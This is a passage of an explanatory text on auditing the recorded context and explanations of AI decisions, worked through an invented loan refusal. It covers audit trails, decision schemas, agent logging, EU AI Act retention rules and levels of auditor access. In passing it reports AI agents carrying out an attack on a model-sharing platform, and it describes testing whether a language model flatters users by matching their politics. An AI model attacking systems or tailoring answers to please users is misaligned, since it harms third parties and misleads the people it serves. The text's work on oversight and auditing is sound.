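# Auditing the recorded context and explanations of AI decisions

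## What a decision record is and what accountability asks of it

Public bodies and companies use automated systems in decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment. These systems either make the decision or produce a score or recommendation for staff to rely on. When someone disputes the outcome, or a regulator wants to know whether the system treats people lawfully, the answer depends heavily on the records the organisation kept at the time. Auditing AI decisions means examining those records to judge the system or its operator. The auditor may be a member of the operator's staff, an outside firm, a regulator, an expert working for a court or an academic researcher.

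### The parts of a record

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank sends her details to a scoring model that it rents from a software company, and the model returns a score of 541. The bank declines anyone below 560, and a loan officer confirms the refusal with one click. The refusal letter gives a short credit history and high existing debt as the reasons. The software company is the *provider* because it supplies the system, and the bank is the *deployer* because it uses the system on real cases.

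The *decision context* is everything that could have shaped the decision: the figures on her form, the file the bank fetched from a credit bureau, the model's version and settings, the cut-off of 560 and the lending rules in force that day. For a system built on a language model, it would also include the instructions the model received, any documents it retrieved and the results of any tools it used.

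The *decision record* is the stored account of this one decision. It consists of the decision's context, the score, any explanation, and what the loan officer did with them. The recorded context can differ from the context the model used. For example, if the bank stored only a link to her file and the bureau corrects the file a week later, the record then leads to data that the model never received.

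The *explanation trace* is the part of the record that contains the reasons given for the decision, here the two in the letter. A statistical method may have computed them, or a language model may have written them. Either way, testing is needed to determine whether they are *faithful*, meaning that they name what actually determined the score.

An *audit trail* is a time-ordered series of records, kept so that any later changes to them are visible. It covers approvals and changes to the system as well as decisions. The bank's trail might record that a manager raised the cut-off from 540 to 560 three weeks before the refusal. The applicant's own data would not show that her score of 541 would have passed a month earlier.

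Some AI systems act in many steps, such as searching files or sending messages. The full log of one run is a *transcript*. It includes the instructions, each use of a tool and its result, and, if the operator keeps it, the *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer.

### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) follows earlier scholarship in tracing the idea to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. The sovereign held subjects to account then, but the direction has since reversed. The word has also broadened and can now mean good governance in general, which makes it hard to establish whether a particular official is accountable.

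Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

Account-giving usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, often explaining and justifying its conduct where something went wrong. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum may judge the conduct. Some scholars think reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, but Bovens also requires the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them. He holds that this possibility separates holding an actor to account from merely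 receiving information that it chooses to give. He uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, many of whom cannot punish anyone but still win redress. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences. For example, many audit offices can expose waste but depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Under this definition, a decision record contributes to the first stage and supplies evidence for the other two. It cannot provide the forum, the duty to answer or the consequences. The bank in the invented case could keep a flawless file on every refusal for ten years without anyone outside having the right to open one. Publishing the record is not enough either because, as Bovens points out, transparency does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum.

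Computer scientists have often used "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes an influential proposal by Weitzner and colleagues, who wanted systems that make data leaks easy to trace and left punishment to the existing legal system. How useful the tracing is then depends on the law. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Joshua Kroll (2020) accepts that record-keeping is the simplest sense of accountability, but adds that records do little to achieve it if people ignore them, never see them or fail to act on them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, 2026), a later paper on the lessons of past disasters, reports a similar failure, in which the hazards were well known beforehand but social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them.

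### Why an explanation of the model seemed too narrow

Many machine-learning models are hard to interpret, and a large body of research has tried to make them explainable. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argued that this research was too narrow, because problems with a decision often originate outside the model, in the purpose managers chose for it, in mistaken assumptions about its use, or in what staff do with its output. They also thought that concentrating on the model could itself do harm, because organisations may never think to record the human side of the process, a gap they call "unwitting opacity".

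Kroll retells a medical example that illustrates the argument. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew they were at higher risk. The hospital had a rule that sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where closer treatment improved their outcomes, and the training data reflected the effect of that treatment. An accurate explanation of the model would have been that asthma lowers the predicted risk. But an auditor would have needed a record of the hospital's admission rule to learn why it does, and why nobody should rely on that prediction.

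Three proposals for a wider kind of record came out of this line of thought.

Provenance methods record where data came from and what happened to it. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) define the term as the use of these methods to expose "decision pipelines", which consist of the chains of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its effects. In their example, a sensor's readings drive a predictive model. A database stores the model's inferences, another program queries the database, and the result goes with a second input into a second model, which triggers an action. A different organisation may run each part, and visibility usually ends at the boundary between organisations. An explanation of the second model will not show that the sensor is faulty, but provenance records would help an investigator find the component and the company that need closer inspection.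 In the loan case, they would trace the figure for "existing debt" from an earlier lender to the credit bureau, the bank and the scoring model.

*Reviewability* focuses on the process of making decisions. Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine whether a public body reached its decision properly rather than whether the outcome was right. One long-standing rule is that decision-makers must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of that without understanding the model's mathematics, by looking at which factors the designers selected, which data they trained the model on and which inputs went into the decision. The framework divides a system's life into four stages and identifies the records each should produce.

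| Stage and its steps | Records to consider | In the invented loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning: problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aims and justification; risks and mitigations; contracts and checks on suppliers | Why the bank wanted automated scoring; its right to audit the software company |
| Model building: data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data; choice of proxies; methods tried and dropped; the definition of fairness in the tests | Which past borrowers the model learned from |
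| Decision-making: deployment, use, consequences | Staff procedures; inputs, outputs, versions and times; human actions; follow-on effects | The score, the cut-off and the officer's click |
| Investigation: audit, disclosure | Who examined the system and why; findings and remedies; what the organisation released, and to whom | The complaint and the bank's reply |

For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. They want these records to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will demand an account. Indiscriminate logging uses storage, endangers privacy and can overwhelm reviewers. The law already requires some of this record-keeping.

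*Traceability* adds purpose to the record. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says it requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and what for, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll derived requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents around the world, and found gaps between these requirements and the available tools. Engineering standards define traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. One definition also includes the degree to which each part of a product shows why it exists. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, interprets these definitions as already pointing towards justification, but observes that organisations approximate traceability with ticket keys and build numbers.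 It treats whether the evidence at the time warranted each step as a further question. A ticket number can link the bank's new cut-off to the manager who approved it without showing whether the manager had good grounds.

The case for all three rests mainly on legal and engineering argument. Singh and colleagues say that much work remains before provenance can operate across organisations, and Cobbe and colleagues present a framework without a field trial. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) criticises the literature for setting out what should be traceable without mapping where provenance breaks down in the recommendation system of a very large platform.

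### The case for reasons

The woman with the refusal letter, however, wants to know what to contest, or what to change before she applies again, and she cannot learn this from a file of model versions and timestamps. Bovens's definition partly supports her, since it obliges the actor to explain and justify, and a log alone is neither an explanation nor a justification. Kroll adds that nobody demands a full causal account of what went on in a human official's brain, and that such an account would be useless if it existed. Bureaucracies instead develop selective, contrastive explanations, which pick out what made the difference between this outcome and another, at a level the recipient can use. A short reason may therefore help her more than a complete record. European data protection law makes some room for this view through a much-debated "right to an explanation".

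Cobbe and colleagues reply that English administrative law has worked without a general duty to give reasons, though withholding reasons for a consequential decision can sometimes be unlawful. They also object to making the public responsible for understanding models that people often have little choice but to submit to. They think people care more about the purpose and outcome of the whole process than about the model.

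That reply works against demands to explain a model's inner workings. It is weaker against the simpler demand for the bank's reasons, because a person who doesn't know why the bank refused her is badly placed to ask for a review. Suppose the letter cites "high existing debt", which reminds her that she repaid a large loan last spring. She now has something to dispute, but somebody has to open the record to find out whether the bureau's file still listed that loan when the model ran.

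### Three separate questions

Kroll begins his chapter with the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which took off on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds later, the standby copy of a software routine crashed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it. The active copy was running the same computation and crashed almost immediately afterwards. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a deviation from course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, and it destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million.

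All of that answers the question of *what happened*. A record can settle this question if it is complete and nobody has altered it.

Explaining *why it happened* takes more. The routine kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after lift-off, but engineers left it running in case the launch was briefly delayed. The inquiry board found that nobody had fully analysed that choice. For an AI decision, Kroll separates the question of which mechanism produced the output from whether it was the right mechanism to use. The loan record may show that the model received a debt figure and returned 541, but it does not show how much the figure mattered. Finding that out requires an experiment or some other analysis, and no experiment on the model can establish whether a bank ought to lend on that basis.

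*Who answers for it* is a question about people and institutions. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have exposed the Ariane fault, and none did. Nobody held any individual or team directly responsible, although the European Space Agency was clearly liable for the cost. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. For Kroll, an actor may be responsible for an outcome because they caused it, were at fault for it, or had a duty concerning it. Software cannot answer for an outcome because only moral agents can, a category in which he includes organisations as well as people.

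In the loan case, the officer's click is the last human act in the record, which makes the officer easy to blame. Kroll notes that people often attribute accidents in automated systems to "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. The software company may have disclaimed liability in its contract, as vendors often do. Courts and regulators commonly handle such cases by holding the organisation as a whole responsible, here the bank, and leaving it to decide which of its staff were responsible.

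## Deciding what to record

A bank has to choose what to record about each decision before it knows which refusals people will dispute. It can rarely fill a gap afterwards, because credit bureaus update their files, suppliers replace their models, and staff forget what was on a screen. A practical way to choose the fields is to identify the data needed to answer the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

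*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an imagined complaint to illustrate what to record. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer, but the bank's underwriters later tell the customer it is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, which customers had access to the chatbot, who approved its release and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues say many organisations have this information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

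### The record of one refusal

The invented loan case shows what each field is for. Suppose the bank uses a scoring model and a language model. A statistical method lists how many points each factor added to or removed from the score. The language model then turns that list into a letter, following the bank's written instructions and lending policy. The entries below are also invented.

| Field | Entry | Question that fails without it |
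|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | Case L-2291, 14 September 2026, 10:42 | Which rules and versions were in force? |
| Input | Application form: net income of €2,450 a month, €8,000 requested | Did the bank assess what she declared? |
| Retrieved documents | Copy of the credit bureau's file as it stood at 10:41, with a car loan of €11,200 and a card balance of €2,300; lending policy, version 12 | Was the debt figure correct? |
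| Model versions | Scoring model 4.2; language model, June 2026 release | Which models should the auditor test? |
| Instruction version | Letter instructions, version 7: "give the two main reasons in plain words" | Did the instructions shape the stated reasons? |
| Settings | Cut-off of 560; temperature of 0.7 for the letter | Would she have passed under another cut-off? |
| Output | Score of 541; recommendation to refuse | What did the system propose before a person acted? |
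| Reasons | Factor list, starting from an average score of 604: existing debt −31, short credit history −24, everything else −8. Letter: short credit history and high existing debt | Does the letter match what the bank computed? |
| What the reviewer saw | The score, the cut-off and the recommendation, without the bureau's file | Could the officer have noticed an error? |
| What the reviewer did | Confirmed the refusal after 19 seconds, with no comment | Did a person consider the case? |
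| Approval of the configuration | Head of retail credit raised the cut-off from 540 to 560 on 24 August, citing rising defaults; risk assessment attached | Who answers for the cut-off? |

The applicant had repaid the car loan in April, but the bureau's file still listed it in September. Suppose the bureau corrects the file on 21 September. If the bank kept only a link, an auditor who follows it in October will find €2,300 of debt and may conclude that the scoring model misread the file or that the letter's second reason was false. With the copy, the auditor can see that the model received a wrong figure and can look for the error at the bureau or the lender that reported the loan.

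The version fields have to identify a model exactly. If the supplier updates its model but keeps the same name, the auditor will test a different model from the one that scored the applicant. The bank can't inspect a model it rents, so its contract has to require the supplier to announce each new version.

Without a record of the settings and the approval, an auditor could examine the scoring model thoroughly, find nothing wrong with it, and never learn that the higher cut-off had decided the outcome. The other setting, temperature, controls how much a language model's wording varies between runs, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the letter.

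The bank needs to record both the factor list and the letter, though either may not accurately reflect how the decision was made. The list puts debt first while the letter puts credit history first, and an auditor who has only the letter can't detect even that small discrepancy.

A screenshot of what the officer saw protects the officer as well as the applicant, because it shows that the file containing the error was not on the screen. The review took 19 seconds, which suggests it may have been nominal, though a single timing proves little. A system that chooses partly at random should also log the probability of each choice, to help the operator later use the records to improve the system.

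### A trail for the system and a schema for the decision

Ojewale and colleagues propose a three-layer audit trail that covers the full life cycle of a language model system, from choosing training data to handling incidents.

The *capture* layer consists of small programs attached to tools the organisation already uses. Each program writes a structured entry when, for example, a training run ends, a new version goes live or someone changes a setting. The *store* layer keeps the entries in order and links each to the one before, which makes later alterations detectable. The *use* layer lets an auditor check the trail for alterations, pull out all the entries on one model or deployment, compare two releases and export a limited set of entries as evidence.

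The design records human decisions as separate events. An *approval* might authorise a dataset or a release. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or scope. In an *attestation*, someone vouches for a claim, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each entry records who made the decision, their reasons, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. In the loan case, the change of cut-off would produce one entry for the new setting and another for the manager's approval, and the auditor could check which came first. If the bank had introduced the new cut-off before finishing its fairness test, a waiver would show who allowed that and until when. An industry could also adopt a stricter profile of the schema, under which a deployment is valid only if it was approved beforehand.

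Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to test the idea. It records training runs and model responses automatically, and staff can enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool. This shows that the software is feasible and needs few changes to existing code, but not whether busy managers would write honest or useful reasons. Ojewale and colleagues leave the study of how people use such trails to future research. They also acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

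*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes one record per decision. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered machine-learning outputs, rules, connections between systems and governance information together. His Decision Event Schema combines all four in a record with six groups of fields.

| Group | Main contents | In the invented loan case |
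|---|---|---|
| Decision context | What triggered the decision; inputs with their sources and versions; active configuration | The form, the bureau's file and the lending policy |
| Decision logic | Model, prediction, rules applied and how they combined; final output | Score of 541; rule to refuse below 560 |
| Decision boundary | Systems that fed the decision or used it, and what happens if one fails | The credit bureau before, the letter-writing model after |
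| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness and age of the data, level of risk | The car loan entry dates from March |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the output, who and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, integrity check, level of detail, retention period | 14 September 2026, 10:42 |

The fourth group would have been useful to the applicant because it includes the age of the oldest input. Seeing that this input dated from March might have prompted someone to check whether she had since repaid the loan.

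Operators can fill in the schema at three levels of detail. A *full* record completes all six groups and is meant for high-stakes or unusual decisions. A *sampled* record is meant for decisions that cross some threshold of risk, and holds the context, the time and a shortened account of the logic and data quality. A *lightweight* record contains little beyond ten required fields. For the loan, these would be an identifier, the type of decision, the kind of logic used, the refusal, the absence of an override, the time, and four items that place the record in sequence and describe its format. The score, the debt and the model version would be missing. An auditor could establish that the bank refused someone's application at 10:42 and that nobody overrode the system, but could not investigate why the application was refused.

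Solozobov recommends at least the sampled level for systems that European law classes as high-risk, and a full record whenever an alert or a human override occurs. But the system sets the level when it makes the decision, and the refusal in the loan case looked routine then because it set off no alert and the officer agreed with it. The schema does record which level applied, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost data.

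Even a full record would leave gaps in the loan case. The schema has no field for the reasons the bank gave the applicant, what the officer saw, or who approved the cut-off. Ojewale and colleagues' design covers the approval, but it keeps individual model responses mostly as summaries that point to more detailed logs elsewhere. The two designs complement each other, and the bank could use the deployment identifier in both to link the decision to the approvals behind it. The bank would still have to add the letter it sent the applicant and a record of what the officer saw on screen.

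A follow-up analysis, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), estimates how much of the schema different systems could fill. Systems that apply fixed rules could fill five of the six groups from their normal operation. Systems that combine a model with rules, like the bank's, could fill them partly, systems that rely on a model alone could fill very little, and AI agents could not fully complete any group. Solozobov based these ratings on an analysis of the designs and did not measure working systems. The paper also notes that many logs hold enough to rerun a decision but too little to judge it. Judging the bank's decision would require the risk assessment behind the cut-off.

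### Recording what agents do

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a result, so its operator has to record the sequence of actions as well as the final output. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, covers managing the risks of agents and lists auditability as one of ten principles (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report defines auditability to mean that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

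They divide the work between the organisations involved. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved documents influenced it. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer has to keep their audit trails consistent. The report also describes OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", which would let users check what an agent did on their behalf without approving every step. The principle is broader than either schema, but it has no list of fields, so an auditor couldn't use it alone to decide whether a particular log is adequate.

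Designers disagree about whether to record an agent's reasoning. Solozobov describes Faramesh, an agent-control system that deliberately omits it. Faramesh records the proposed action, the policy version, the state of the system and whether the policy permitted the action. This is enough to check whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and it avoids treating the agent's own account as fact. But if a permitted action turns out to be harmful, investigators have no record of reasoning that might suggest what led to it. A log that includes the reasoning gives them that lead, although someone still has to test whether the reasoning is faithful.

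Existing descriptions of agents are often vague about authority. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents released since 2020, chosen because they gave enough detail about how the agents run. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical documentation and engineering notes. One coder judged whether each document described certain functions clearly, described them partly or left them unclear. Thirty-seven documents clearly described records of what the agent did. Seventeen clearly described the limits of its authority, 38 described them partly and 8 left them unclear. Only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only 1 clearly described a way for people to challenge what the agent had done.

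Shi and DiFranzo attribute part of this to the purpose of the traces, which mainly help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or whether the message contained private data. A software log may preserve every edit to a shared file without recording why the agent was allowed to change it.

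The study's sample isn't representative, and no second coder checked the judgements. The study covers only what the documents make public, so an operator may keep detailed records of authority that no outsider has seen. Many of the research papers were written to show what an agent can do, so there was no particular reason to discuss permissions in them. Still, the pattern held when the researchers separated the papers from the other sources. The findings support the modest conclusion that outsiders can usually learn more about what an agent does than about who allowed it.

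If the bank in the loan case used an agent to send its refusal letters, the log would therefore need to include the text and time of each email, the request that started the task, the permission that let the agent write to customers, and the name of whoever granted it. In the loan record, the field for approving the configuration records the equivalent approval, but an agent may need such an entry for each consequential action.

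### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. The leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that these include AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, so the bank's scoring model would count as high-risk.

Solozobov quotes the main provisions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it once it is on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

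This wording lists the log's purposes but not its fields. It doesn't specifically require a copy of the bureau's file, the text of the letter or the name of the manager who approved the cut-off, although a bank might need some of these to meet those purposes. Solozobov also reads Article 12 as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the words he quotes don't mention tampering. It's safer to justify protection against alteration as sensible engineering.

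The duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the previous date as 2 August 2026, six weeks before the invented refusal. For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028.

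Under the amended text, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model after December 2027 without taking on these logging duties, as long as nobody significantly changes the model's design.

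The Omnibus gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Logging standards are in development, prEN 18229-1 in Europe and ISO/IEC 24970 internationally. Until they are finished, as Solozobov observes, engineers have to translate the legal text into log fields on their own, and two banks could reach quite different results.

Six months is also short for a dispute about credit. If the Act's minimum applied to the invented refusal, the bank could delete the log in mid-March 2027. If it did, an applicant who discovered the bureau's error in April would be too late. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose may mean keeping logs longer. To check whether the scoring model predicts defaults, an auditor needs records of accepted loans that are old enough for borrowers to have defaulted, which can take years. The bank never finds out whether refused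 applicants would have repaid.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the EU body that enforces parts of the Act, to order operators under its supervision to retain data and documents, but such an order can't recover a field that nobody recorded.

### Privacy, staff monitoring and cost

A complete loan record is sensitive because it contains a person's income and debts, and the bank would keep thousands of these records. European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Several techniques reduce the exposure of personal data, but each makes the auditor's work somewhat harder.

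*Hashing* replaces data with a short code computed from it. The same data always produce the same code, and even a small change produces a different one. Solozobov recommends recording personal inputs this way. If the bank stored only a hash of the bureau's file, an auditor could later confirm that a copy supplied by the bureau was the one the model received, but couldn't read the debts from the hash. If the bureau had since corrected its file and nobody had kept the old version, the hash wouldn't match the corrected file, and the auditor could tell that something had changed but not what.

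Hashing also protects short values poorly. There are only a few thousand plausible monthly incomes in whole euros, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. Adding a secret random value before hashing makes this much harder, as long as the bank stores the secret elsewhere. Solozobov's claim that hashing satisfies the legal duty to minimise data seems too confident for fields like income.

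*Redaction* removes or masks parts of a record. The bank could hide the applicant's name and account numbers and keep the debts and dates, which would be enough to investigate the car loan. But an auditor looking for indirect discrimination might need the applicant's postcode, because in some cities it reveals a good deal about a person's ethnic background. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata, such as versions and times, to raw text. Metadata works well for showing which configuration was running, but less well for explaining a language model's output, which can depend on the exact wording of a document it retrieved.

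*Tiered access* keeps the detail but limits who can open it. The main trail holds identifiers, versions, times and hashes, while a separate, more tightly controlled store holds the bureau's file and the letter. Ojewale and colleagues say the organisation should also log each time somebody inspects the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for developers, auditors and the people affected, tied to the same action identifier so that later explanations stay connected to the original event. The separate store needs its own protection because logs can contain sensitive inputs and become targets for attack, as Bengio and colleagues report from Google's guidance on agents.

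Permanent records also create a problem when a person asks for their data to be erased. Solozobov suggests keeping personal data outside the sealed record, or encrypting it and later destroying the key. For corrections, the schema adds a linked entry and leaves the old one unchanged. The bureau's correction of 21 September would appear beside the original file, so an auditor could see both what was true and what the model had received.

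The loan officer also has an interest in the record. A log that times each click can show that the bank gives its officers too many cases to review properly, but a manager could also use it to discipline whoever works slowest. Ojewale and colleagues warn that keeping logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues in which record-keeping for accountability changed how organisations worked and met resistance. Timing officers could also make the evidence less reliable, since those who know they are being timed may leave the screen open for longer. The Decision Event Schema replaces staff names with pseudonyms by default and records roles separately, so an auditor can study the review process before anyone identifies an individual.

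A lender that decides 1,000 applications a day can store a full record of each decision, but a payment network that checks 10,000 transactions a second has good reason to keep full records for only some. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a lightweight record, 2 to 5 kilobytes for a sampled one and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. At the upper estimate, full records would take up about 7 gigabytes a year for the lender, not counting copies of documents, and about 17 terabytes a day for the payment network. He also expects full records to cut the speed of tamper-evident logging by a factor of 10 to 50, though he extrapolated this from other systems' benchmarks rather than measuring it.

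## Getting access to the record

A bank may hold only part of the evidence about a loan it refused, while firms the applicant has never heard of hold the rest.

### Who holds which part

In the invented loan case, the bank has the decision record and the approval of the cut-off. The credit bureau has the history of the applicant's file, including the date each lender reported each debt. The software company has the scoring model, its training data and test results, and perhaps its own log of the bank's requests. If the company runs the model on servers rented from a cloud host, the host may have backups and login records, but it probably can't tell which of them concern a loan.

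The applicant has dealt only with the bank, so she will probably complain there first. By then, the software company may have deleted its record of the request. Suppose it deletes log entries after 30 days. The bank refused her on 14 September 2026, so the entry is deleted on 14 October. She spends several weeks asking the bureau about the car loan and complains to the bank on 2 November. The bank can still show what it sent to the company, but nobody can compare that with what the company received. If a faulty connection had dropped a field or mixed up two applicants, the best evidence of the fault would be gone before anyone looked for it. The AI Act's minimum retention period doesn't apply yet, so it wouldn't have helped.

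The bank could prevent this by contractually requiring the company to keep its logs as long as the bank keeps its own and to stop deleting them when a dispute begins. If no such contract is in place, an auditor should ask every firm involved to preserve its data before the analysis begins.

Even when the data survive, the firm that holds them often decides how much outsiders can see. For example, OpenAI limited what outside investigators could see when they examined its agents' 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

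### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts a classification of access from software security to AI. With *black-box* access, an auditor can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. With *white-box* access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes on the way to an output, and can train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how people built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which an auditor with white-box access may still lack.

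Casper and colleagues focused mainly on audits of AI systems. Someone investigating a single decision also needs the decision's log and often needs to talk to the people involved. The table shows how each kind of access applies to the loan case.

| Access | In the invented loan case | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Refusal letters sent to many applicants | Whether outcomes or stated reasons follow a suspicious pattern | What the model received |
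| Logs | The full record of case L-2291 | Which data, versions and settings led to the refusal | How much the outdated car loan mattered |
| Ability to query the model | The same application, resubmitted without the car loan | How the score responds to that change | How the model treats inputs nobody has tried |
| Weights | The scoring model itself | How the model computes a score, and where rare failures may lie | Why its developers built it that way |
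| Training data and documents | Past borrowers' data; test reports | Whether a fault began in the data or in a design choice | Whether staff followed the documents |
| Staff interviews | The loan officer and the head of retail credit | What people understood, and how practice differed from procedure | Whether their memories are accurate, unless logs confirm them |

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why querying a system is not enough. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so an auditor can find failures by querying it but can't rule them out. The result depends on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows them in advance can correct those answers without correcting the underlying fault. Black-box access also hides the separate parts of a system. For example, if the auditor of the loan system sees only "accept" or "refuse", they can't tell whether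 a refusal came from the scoring model or from the cut-off.

An example from Casper and colleagues shows what access to a model's internals adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model gives different answers to conservative and liberal users to please them. With queries alone, the auditor can look for examples and report finding none. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the values the model computes. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so is unlikely to act on them. A bank could run the same test on a language model that reads loan applications, to check whether it infers ethnicity from names. The result would still be uncertain because a classifier can fail for other reasons, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

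Outside-the-box access helps an auditor trace a problem to its source. Casper and colleagues cite studies of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. They also point out that an auditor who knows which tests the developer ran can focus on what those tests missed.

They conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditor had. "We found no evidence of discrimination" means little if the auditor only ran 500 queries, but considerably more if the auditor examined the model, its training data and its past decisions.

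A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query a system, should be the minimum for any informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model, and lets auditors test situations that have not yet occurred. It also carries fewer risks than stronger access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since this one also discusses when auditors need more than black-box access, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful.

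The later paper, however, goes too far in saying that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the system people use, with the same version and settings. For a dispute over one refusal, the auditor needs the log first, because it shows which model to query and which inputs to submit. To investigate a suspected bias across thousands of applicants, the auditor also needs to query the model and examine its training data.

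Companies often resist deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk:

- The company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run their tests on it remotely.
- Auditors can develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the company can then run them on the real ones.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities.
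- Contracts and professional rules can bind auditors to secrecy and bar conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. But they also say nobody has yet worked out how to build a remote interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure. Even if a company withholds the weights, an outsider could reconstruct them from some of the values the model computes. They suggest letting companies object to a particular request and have someone else rule on the objection.

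### What an affected person can demand

The applicant in the loan case is unlikely to get any of this technical access. Her main route in the European Union is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

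The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet held the evidence about the scoring, although the phone company had made the refusal.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the firm, finding that it had explained too little. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data received "equal weighting". The ruling became final. The firm supplied nothing new, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK then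 went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

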